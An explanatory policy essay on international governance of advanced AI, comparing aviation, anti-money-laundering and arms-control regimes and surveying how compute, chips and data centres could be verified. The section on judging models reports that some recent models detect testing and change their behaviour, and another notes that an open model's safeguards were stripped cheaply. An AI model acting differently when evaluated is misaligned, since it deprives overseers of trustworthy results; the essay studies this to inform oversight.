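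Nuclear technology also has both civilian and military uses, but the IAEA checks that civilian material doesn't move into weapons. Nobody has that task for AI. Chatham House says the exclusion of military uses leaves it unclear how the new UN bodies will treat dual-use technology. If the panel reports on a model that can break into computer systems, it can warn about criminals using it but not about armies.

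## How binding does the legal mandate need to be?

The strength of a mandate depends only partly on whether it is legally binding. Governments around the world have rewritten their banking laws to follow FATF's recommendations, which have no legal force. The Biological Weapons Convention legally binds nearly every state, but nobody checks whether they comply.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

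*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides legal strength into three parts that can vary separately. Obligation is whether a rule legally binds states. Precision is how clearly it defines what they should do. Delegation is how much authority states give a third party, such as a court or secretariat, to interpret and apply the rule.

The first five ratings below come from Abbott and colleagues, and the last three apply their criteria to other cases.

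| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests | High | High | Almost none |
| 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | High | Low | Low |
| 1987 Montreal Protocol | High | High | Low |
| 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security | None | Moderate | Little |
| ICAO standards | Partial, since states may opt out | High | Moderate |
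| FATF recommendations | None | High | Moderate |
| Council of Europe AI convention | High | Low | Low |

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could test whether stronger law improves it, instead of assuming that it does. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue that states often prefer softer arrangements. A government that can't predict where a technology is heading may accept a rule that is precise or binding, but not both.

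### Aviation: standards with a way out

ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, lets its governing council adopt technical standards by a two-thirds vote and put them in annexes. A state that finds a standard impracticable can lawfully depart from it, but must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. Many states have departed from standards without telling ICAO.

The pressure to comply comes mostly from another clause, which requires states to recognise one another's aircraft certificates and crew licences as long as the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Chinese law repeats this condition, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed other countries' regulators since 1992 and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls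 short. Usually, though, the airlines keep their existing American routes but can't add new ones.

ICAO began its own compulsory audits in 1999. Its auditors ask each government several hundred questions about its laws, inspectors and procedures, and the score is the percentage of satisfactory answers. ICAO's *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024* gives an average of 68.67%, with only 56.05% for accident investigation. The average reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, and one of the main weaknesses was in fixing known problems. Individual countries can improve much faster. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026.

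Thailand's experience shows how the pressure works. In early 2015 ICAO auditors found serious gaps in how the government licensed its airlines. ICAO never imposed a penalty itself, but Japan, South Korea and China soon restricted new Thai flights, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's rating that December. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its international airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the country's rating until 2025.

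It is harder to show that ICAO's work saves lives. Trager and colleagues cite a fall in accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but jet engines, radar and better training would have prevented many accidents without ICAO. Short-term figures are also erratic. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that fatal accidents fell from 0.27 per million departures in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387, mostly because of one Air India crash. The Thai case is better evidence, but it shows only that a government changed its behavior.

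### FATF: lists that bind no one

The G7 created FATF in 1989. Its 40 recommendations to governments include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Experts from other countries check each government's laws against the recommendations, then visit to judge whether the system achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as convicting money launderers.

FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", where they agree to an action plan, and puts the worst cases on a "black list". NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026) reports that Monaco joined the grey list in June 2024 and had substantially completed its plan by October 2026. FATF removed it on 30 October, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*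 (2026). Iran, North Korea and Myanmar stayed on the black list. FATF also warned Vietnam about slow reform, Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

National law can turn these lists into binding duties. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that British banks and other regulated firms must make extra checks on business with any country on the black list. The regulations refer to whatever list FATF has most recently published, so when FATF changes the list at one of its three meetings a year, British firms' duties change without a vote in Parliament. Until June 2026, the same duty also covered countries on the grey list.

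According to Trager and colleagues, 36% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2012 and 76% in 2022. These figures mostly describe laws on paper, and the same FATF review found that many countries still struggled to enforce them. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries brought their laws on terrorist financing into line sooner than others. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Countries tend to have other problems when FATF lists them, which may explain some of that fall. Nobody has a good measure of whether money laundering has fallen.

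The system also does harm. Banks often find it cheaper to drop a risky group of customers than to check each one. In 2015 the Californian bank that handled most money transfers from the United States to Somalia closed the transfer companies' accounts after American regulators criticised its controls. Some governments have used FATF's rules as a pretext to restrict charities that criticise them. FATF acknowledged both problems in a review begun in 2021, and it narrowed its recommendation on charities in 2023.

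### The largest markets do the enforcing

In both fields, the real penalty comes from outside the organisation, when foreign regulators refuse a country's flights or foreign banks become wary of dealing with it. The standard's legal status matters less than whether the country needs access to those markets. North Korea needs little from Western banks and has stayed on the black list for more than a decade.

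The pressure also runs mostly from large markets to small ones. In 2016 FATF's evaluators gave the United States their lowest rating for its rules on revealing who owns companies, but FATF never put the country on either list. Few banks could have stopped dealing with the United States even if it had been listed.

A treaty is still useful because it limits powerful states as well as weak ones. A state that meets ICAO's standards has a legal right to have its licences recognised, whereas a country on FATF's grey list has no court to appeal to and, unless it is a member, no vote on the standards.

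### Keeping the rules current

Governments can take years to ratify a change to a treaty, so organisations that deal with technology usually put the details in annexes that are easier to amend. ICAO's annexes change after a vote in its council, unless a majority of member states object.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, treats a government's silence on a technical amendment as consent, a method called tacit acceptance. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. This took so long that governments rewrote the procedure in 1974. Now a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. The process still takes at least about 18 months after adoption.

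The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a simplified procedure for changing its schedules. Members first used it to add chemicals in November 2019, when they listed Novichok nerve agents after the poisoning in England. The change took effect in June 2020.

The last column below compares these delays with the falling cost of training AI models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that first cost $100 million would cost $100 million × 10^(−*m*/24) after *m* months.

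| Rule | Event that prompted it | Rule in effect | Months | Later cost of a $100 million model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF guidance on cryptocurrency | G20 request, March 2018 | June 2019 | 15 | $24 million |
| Novichok agents in the chemical schedules | Poisoning in England, March 2018 | June 2020 | 27 | $7.5 million |
| IMO code on ship and port security | Attacks of September 2001 | July 2004 | 34 | $3.8 million |
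| ICAO standard on tracking airliners | Loss of flight MH370, March 2014 | November 2018 | 56 | $0.5 million |

If negotiators wrote a rule for models that cost more than $100 million and took as long as the OPCW's members did, equally capable models would cost $7.5 million by the time the rule applied. The estimate of how fast costs fall dates from 2023 and the real rate varies, but even half that rate would leave a fixed threshold badly out of date.

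FATF was the fastest of the four to write rules, probably because countries didn't have to ratify them. But many countries have been slow to comply. In 2025, six years after FATF issued its guidance on cryptocurrency, fewer than a third of the countries assessed largely complied with it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion covers even new poisons, so it deals with delay better than the treaty's amendment procedure does. Novichoks were already illegal weapons before the treaty listed them in 2019. Listing them added duties to declare them and accept inspections, and strict limits on producing and transferring them. An AI treaty could likewise state a broad duty, such as preventing models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and put compute thresholds and tests in an annex. The broad duty would cover a new kind of model at once, but compliance would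 be harder to verify until the annex was updated.

### Certifying governments instead of companies

Ho and colleagues suggested an organisation that would set AI safety standards, help governments carry them out and perhaps monitor compliance. They doubted whether its standards could keep up and why states would join. Trager and colleagues offer an answer to the second problem, which they call jurisdictional certification. It copies ICAO, the IMO and FATF and works as follows:

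1. Countries with leading AI industries set up national regulators and help others do the same.
2. A group of states creates an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards with those regulators.
3. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them, then certifies the countries that pass.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
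5. Members may also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to those countries.
6. After some time, members may have to adopt these trade limits to keep their own certificates.

The last step is meant to solve an old problem with sanctions. Each government normally prefers to let others bear the cost of punishing an offender. Here the punishment happens automatically unless governments act together to stop it.

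The standards might require licences for frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. Trager and colleagues gave 10^24 operations as an example of a threshold for models. A year later the EU singled out models above 10^25, which shows how quickly such thresholds change. A small country without a regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies.

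Companies would show their secrets only to their own government, and the organisation would inspect that government. This reduces the conflict between detection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. The plan might not need a treaty, because the pressure would come from national trade laws. Trager and colleagues think those laws would comply with WTO rules, which allow exceptions for safety and security. A country shut out of a large market would probably dispute that.

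Researchers already grade governments in a similar way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) places states in tiers by their rules for AI agents. A state reaches the top tier only if it has rules on permissions, human oversight and traceability, and a regulator has acted. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) puts more weight on certifying the AI systems themselves, and would extend the accreditation networks through which countries already accept one another's product certificates. The two approaches could work together, since the reliability of a product certificate depends on how well the country checks whoever issued it.

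### Where certification could fail

The most serious difficulty would be refusing a certificate to the United States or China. Aviation and banking rules work because large markets can shut out small offenders, but the leading AI developers are in the two largest national economies. Trager and colleagues admit that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over nuclear or aviation safety. They suggest reserving board seats for the leading AI states, which might persuade those states to join but would also give them more say over their own certificates.

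A customs officer can't see which AI model helped to design a car or write its software, whereas an aircraft has to land at an airport, where inspectors can look at it. The import ban would work best for AI services that companies sell openly and worst for models that anyone can download. Trager and colleagues say export controls would have to evolve to deal with software.

National regulators can also fail. Most countries accepted the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. An audit of a country's laws and staffing may miss a regulator that has grown too close to a company. Such closeness is a particular danger when the company knows far more about the technology than the regulator does.

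Writing the standards could leak secrets even if certification doesn't. If a developer finds a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the organisation needs to know so that it can lower its compute threshold, but telling the organisation might alert rivals. A state could recommend a new threshold without giving its reasons. Other members would have to trust the recommendation, much as the IAEA's members have to trust intelligence whose source they can't see.

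The trade limits could also unravel. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could lead other countries to leave in a cascade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains from membership only while members make up more than 40% of its AI trade. If members account for 55% and one that accounts for 20% leaves, the share drops to 35% and the country has a reason to leave too.

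Finally, the plan leaves out military and intelligence systems. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, say these need a distinct approach. A government could therefore hold a certificate while its military trained a model that violated the civilian standards.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a binding AI treaty in May 2024 and opened it to countries outside Europe. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the treaty covers the whole life of an AI system and requires more of governments where the risk is greater.

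Parties to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess and reduce risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether some uses need a ban. They must also report to one another on what they have done. These duties are binding but imprecise, because the convention sets no compute limits or safety tests and creates no inspectorate.

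These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the same duties and taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will rely on its AI Act. Two parties can comply with the treaty while treating the same company differently.

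Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, though they are supposed to respect international law in those activities. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless testing could affect people's rights, and this may exempt much of a frontier laboratory's work before a release. Defence and security exemptions are common, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds them across its sample. The separate rules for these fields are often unpublished, the paper notes, so outsiders can't tell whether a government has any.

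By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member state, so four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three member states. The convention takes effect more than three months after that, so as of December 2026 it could not be in force before April 2027.

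### Start broad or start narrow?

The Council of Europe calls its AI treaty a framework convention. Such a treaty sets out general duties and leaves the demanding ones to later agreements, often called protocols. This gives governments time to learn about a problem and get used to working together. The best precedent is the ozone agreements, where the Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention after only two years.

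Climate change is a discouraging precedent. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and agreed to binding emissions cuts for rich countries in 1997, but those cuts took effect only in 2005, without the United States, and global emissions kept rising. The ozone negotiators, by contrast, had clear evidence of damage and only a few producers to deal with, which could sell substitutes. AI also has few leading developers, but they have no substitute to sell, and experts still disagree about the size of the danger.

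The alternative is to start with one narrow binding rule. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it took effect that October. Talks on a complete ban had stalled for years over inspections, so the three governments left out underground tests and settled for a rule they could check from a distance. However, they continued testing underground, and France and China stayed out of the treaty, with France testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

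*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a narrow treaty for AI. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a compute threshold and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. This treaty would be much more demanding than the 1963 nuclear test ban, because it would let outsiders halt valuable work and compliance couldn't be verified from a distance.

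Speed is an advantage of the narrow treaty. The Council of Europe opened its convention for signature in September 2024, and as of December 2026, 27 months later, it has yet to bind anyone. Adding Novichoks to the chemical schedules took the same amount of time. A protocol with real limits would need another round of negotiation and ratification. A narrow treaty can also become outdated, but its founders could write the basic duty into the text and let members update the threshold by tacit acceptance.

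The right choice also depends on what the rule requires of states. For common safety standards, which many developers might accept anyway, a non-binding body like FATF could start with a few large markets and would not need ratification. But limiting their own AI development would mean giving up something valuable, so the leading states would each do it only if they expected the others to do the same. They would need a precise rule to know what counts as cheating, and a government would damage its reputation more by breaking the rule if it were legally binding. If the United States and China won't accept a binding rule, a framework convention would keep them talking but would not restrain either country.

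## Could an international body check what is done with advanced AI?

A treaty limiting AI development would restrain the United States and China only if each could tell whether the other was complying. Inspectors could already count chips and visit large data centres, but confirming what the chips have calculated is much harder, and nobody has a reliable measure of how dangerous a finished model is.

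### What there is to inspect

To make a frontier model, a developer runs thousands of chips in a data centre for weeks or months. This training run produces a file of weights. The developer then tests and adjusts the model before selling access to it or publishing the weights.

| | What an inspector could measure | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, type, serial numbers, rough location | What they calculate |
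| Data centres | Size, cooling equipment, power use, network traffic | Small or disguised sites; whether a steady load is AI or, say, climate modelling |
| Training runs | Chip-hours, logs, samples that inspectors can rerun | Runs that nobody declares |
| Model weights | Whether a file matches the declared model | Copies held elsewhere |
| Finished models | Performance on chosen questions and tasks | Abilities that the tests miss |
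| Staff | Who works on what; answers in interviews | Ideas, and work done in private |

Most proposals start with compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons: large training runs use enough power to be detectable, governments can deny people access to chips, and engineers can count operations. But unlike uranium, chips give off no radiation for a border detector to pick up.

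Inspectors would check that a state's declarations are correct and complete, two tasks that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) takes from the IAEA. Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in the 1980s shows why inspectors need to check for activities a state has not declared.

### A training run that shrinks

Suppose that inspectors want to detect any training run of 10^26 operations. Each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, but achieves only 40% of that in practice:

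10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could do this with about 29,000 chips in 100 days. Nvidia's later B200 chip is a little over twice as fast, so about 13,000 of them would be enough. To avoid such conversions, researchers often measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents".

Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If that compute falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years it is a ninth of what it was, and about 3,200 H100s can reach the same level in the same 100 days. By contrast, physics sets a rough minimum for the plutonium in a bomb, so the IAEA can keep using its significant quantity of 8 kg for decades.

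Threefold is a cautious estimate of yearly progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) derives it from the falling price of using AI models, so it is only an indirect guide to training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. The highest figure, about 60-fold, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligent AI. That figure is based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

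| Yearly fall in compute needed | H100s needed for 100 days, two years later |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 3,200 |
| 4 times | 1,800 |
| 10 times | 290 |
| 60 times | 8 |

The last row is more a warning than a forecast, because MIRI's average depends on subjective weights and the rate might not hold for two years. But the range is so wide that negotiators couldn't know how soon a fixed threshold would become useless.

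How much this matters depends on the treaty's purpose. If members want to watch the most capable models, inspectors can concentrate on the largest data centres, because leading developers tend to use any savings to train better models. If members want to prevent anyone from gaining a particular ability, such as designing a dangerous virus, the number of places to watch grows every year.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel could regularly revise the threshold, lowering it whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before. This would keep the rule up to date, but each reduction would bring more companies and universities under it.

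### Keeping track of chips

New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at those factories could enter each chip in a registry and follow it to a declared data centre. If a factory refused inspection, members could stop supplying it with machines.

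Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, about 35 times as many as the example run needs. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with access to governments' and companies' records should do better.

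A registry also needs a way to detect when chips move. In December 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several ways to check where chips are. The paper is mainly for American export officials, but an international inspectorate could use the same methods.

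One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server. Only that chip can answer, because the answer depends on a secret key stored inside it. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 600 km of the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method doesn't work while chips are in transit, and a capable adversary might distort the timing.

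Researchers have tried a simple location check on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. In March 2026 the American chip industry's trade association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A congressman who co-sponsored the bill says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

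Inspectors could also choose serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to deliver those chips to a nearby office. If 5% of an owner's chips are missing, a request for 60 chips has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Small diversions are much harder to catch. If an owner of a million chips has diverted 3,200, inspectors would have to request about 935 chips to have the same chance of including one that was diverted.

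### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Satellite images can show the equipment that cools chips, though not the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten compare data centres of three sizes. The worldwide numbers come from a 2023 estimate that probably missed some Chinese and company-owned sites.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Outward signs | Data centres with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
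| 10,000 | 10 megawatts (MW) | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Somewhere between the other two rows |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 |

In one test, software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. The cluster of 29,000 H100s in the example would draw about 29 MW, so satellites should find it. Two years later, with threefold progress, a cluster of 3,200 would draw about 3 MW. Even today, 10,000 H100s could finish the original run in 290 days.

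The 10 MW limit comes from a single small study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the study didn't test sites that someone had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Electricity records help a little because data centres draw steady power day and night, but aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw power this way.

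Some proposed treaties would need far better detection than this. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that would ban training runs above a limit between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. The strictest, a draft agreement by MIRI researchers, would forbid a run that needs only about 290 H100s for 100 days. It would also require monitoring groups of as few as 16 H100s. Satellites can't find 16 chips in a basement, so such a rule depends on registering chips before anyone can hide them.

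### Inside the building

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors compare serial numbers with shipping records, check that machines are running and look for missing equipment. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. Inspectors can also be deceived. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of a smuggling scheme in which non-working replicas stood in for servers already shipped to China. Inspection by live video is cheaper, but AI can now generate fake footage, so inspectors would have to ask staff to do unexpected things on camera.

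Seeing the chips doesn't reveal what they are calculating, but power use and network traffic offer some clues. In tests with cooperative operators, software using such clues recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it on operators who try to disguise their work.

Proof of training is a more precise idea. During a run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights and a record of the data used. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the run, repeat them on a computer that both sides trust, and check that the results match the saved weights. A developer who had lied about the data or the amount of compute would find it hard to produce a consistent record. However, researchers haven't proved that existing versions are secure, nor have they made them practical for frontier models.

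Chips could also monitor themselves. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but engineers designed these to find faults rather than detect cheating. A chip built for inspection would protect its counter from tampering and might stop working unless a regulator renewed its digital licence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a whole data centre and the outside world instead, to avoid relying on chips that one side built.

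Ansari rates 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to use. The table gives the main ones.

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Data-centre inspections, rough power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records, analysis of trade data, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no new science | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
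| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters, proof of training, secure areas on chips that certify what ran there, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that can start only when several governments approve them cryptographically |

Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop secure counters and similar features, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari worries that chipmaking may be less concentrated by then, making it harder to require the features everywhere. He estimates that the window for doing so will close between about 2032 and 2036.

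His main conclusion is that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature, but his own ratings are a little more encouraging. Inspections, power monitoring and chip registries also score highly for treaty use, and all three are available now or nearly so. A treaty could start with them, as long as its rules covered things these methods can measure, such as how many chips each data centre holds. It couldn't yet enforce a rule about what data a model learned from. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

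### Asking the people who do the work

Some important AI research needs very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers had created about half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. If a treaty limited chips but not research, the compute needed to reach a given capability would therefore keep falling. Enforcing limits on research would require monitoring people.

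The number of people to monitor is manageable. Scher thinks tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, though the estimate ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom one counts. Inspectors could interview them, as they can interview plant staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors could also work full-time inside the leading companies, much as American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

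Whistleblowers might be more useful than either. They revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme when satellites and diplomats couldn't. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards and asylum for informants and their families.

These checks become less effective as AI takes over the research. A secret project that once needed hundreds of scientists might need only a few people and many copies of an AI system, so fewer people could report it. Scher adds that AI systems are easier to copy than human researchers and harder to detect, but that monitoring them intensively would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people would.

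Monitoring researchers would be a serious intrusion, especially since much of the work is ordinary computer science. Scher doesn't say which research a treaty should ban, and nobody can check compliance until that is defined.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, inspectors can no longer tell who has them. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free software lets people run small ones on home computers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards for less than $0.20, using far too little compute to trigger any threshold.

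Supporters of verification can reply that a large training run is visible and happens before the model is published, so a treaty could require tests before the developer releases the weights. This would help with new frontier models if the treaty covered every leading developer. It can't undo earlier releases, and it would miss models from developers below the threshold.

Gomes objects to simply restricting access. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer AI chips. For many other countries, open weights are the main way to use AI without depending on American or Chinese companies. If governments cut off access to open weights, people may turn to smuggled chips, unofficial copies and foreign services that nobody inspects. He would allow wide distribution and build safeguards into the chips that run the models.

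That plan would come too late, because chips with such safeguards are years away and the models already run on ordinary computers without them. Gomes is more convincing on the drawbacks of restriction than on the alternative. For weights that are already public, governments will have to rely mostly on other protections, such as controlling the laboratory materials needed to make a virus.

### Computing in many places at once

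Most verification plans assume that developers train frontier models in a few huge data centres. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections, though frontier models are much larger. Milton Mueller, a critic whom Ansari cites, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would mean controlling all networked computers.

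This objection goes too far for now. It is unclear whether scattered computers can keep up with the frontier, and spreading the chips out doesn't reduce the number in the registry. Scher also points out that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at large scale, so a developer who wants to lead still eventually needs a lot of compute. But the objection gets stronger as the chips needed become fewer and more ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten left consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, and nobody could register every gaming computer.

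Training compute is also a weaker measure of a model's capability than it once was. A model can give better answers if it uses more compute on each question, after the training run that inspectors measured. Ansari found almost no work on how to verify limits on this later use of compute.

### Secrets and sovereignty

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets applies strongly to AI. The weights of a frontier model are very valuable, can fit on a few disks and may also have military uses. An inspector with full access to the computers could copy the weights or learn how the company trained the model.

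Several proposed methods aim to let inspectors check compliance without seeing the underlying information. In proof of training, parts of the training could be repeated on a neutral computer that neither side can read freely. Scher suggests that an AI system could review a company's code and report only violations. Both sides would have to trust that system, and a clever developer might fool it.

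Today's methods avoid much of the problem because they are crude. Counting chips and measuring power use reveals to a rival how much compute a country has and where it is, but not how its models work. In a war, the rival could still use that information to choose targets. Iran's complaint that inspection reports could help an attacker would apply to data centres too.

Military computing is harder to include, because exempting it would leave the same gap as in the certification plan, while covering it would mean sending inspectors into some of a country's most secret buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten chose to study only technical limits, and they accept that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical limits do.

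Another objection is that built-in off-switches would give the few countries that design and make AI chips, above all the United States, the power to shut down computers in other countries. The IAEA, by contrast, cannot shut down reactors remotely. Some researchers suggest requiring a majority of governments to agree before anyone uses such a switch, but nobody has worked out the details.

### Who is able to judge a model?

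A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being able to design one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that there is no equivalent way to check AI capabilities. Overseers have to be able to evaluate the models they oversee, which becomes harder as the models grow more capable. Some recent models detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and access to the weights and training logs doesn't solve this problem.

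Outside evaluators already struggle with simpler obstacles. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that AI companies have limited what evaluators could see and given them very little time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges similar to an employee's, but disputes over what the evaluators may publish have begun. A test result applies only to the version of the model tested, so evaluators have to start again when the company updates it.

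Governments are beginning to require outside checks on AI developers. A July 2026 Illinois law requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits of catastrophic risks every year, starting in 2028. California will certify evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. An international body would need similar access in several countries at once, including to models that their governments regard as strategic assets.

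Rost's argument leaves room for inspection, because many useful checks don't require understanding the model better than its developer does. Inspectors can confirm how much compute a company used, whether it ran a required test and whether it secured the weights. They can also put the burden of proof on the developer, as aviation regulators do when a manufacturer wants a new aircraft approved. Negative claims, such as "this model can't help anyone build a weapon", are harder to verify. If testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, it may lack the ability, or they may just not have found it.

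AI systems could do some of the judging, which would help inspectors keep up, but governments would then have to agree on whose AI to trust. Rost's evidence for a general pattern is also limited. He rated six cases by himself, and the arrangements for the most capable AI were among the weakest by design, so he can't tell whether the models or the institutions caused the problems.

### How far does the comparison with the IAEA go?

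The idea of an "IAEA for AI" spread among researchers, companies and governments in 2023. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the usual criticisms of the idea: the IAEA has trouble enforcing its rules, AI develops faster than institutions can respond, private companies play a much larger part in AI than in nuclear technology, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has united governments on the danger.

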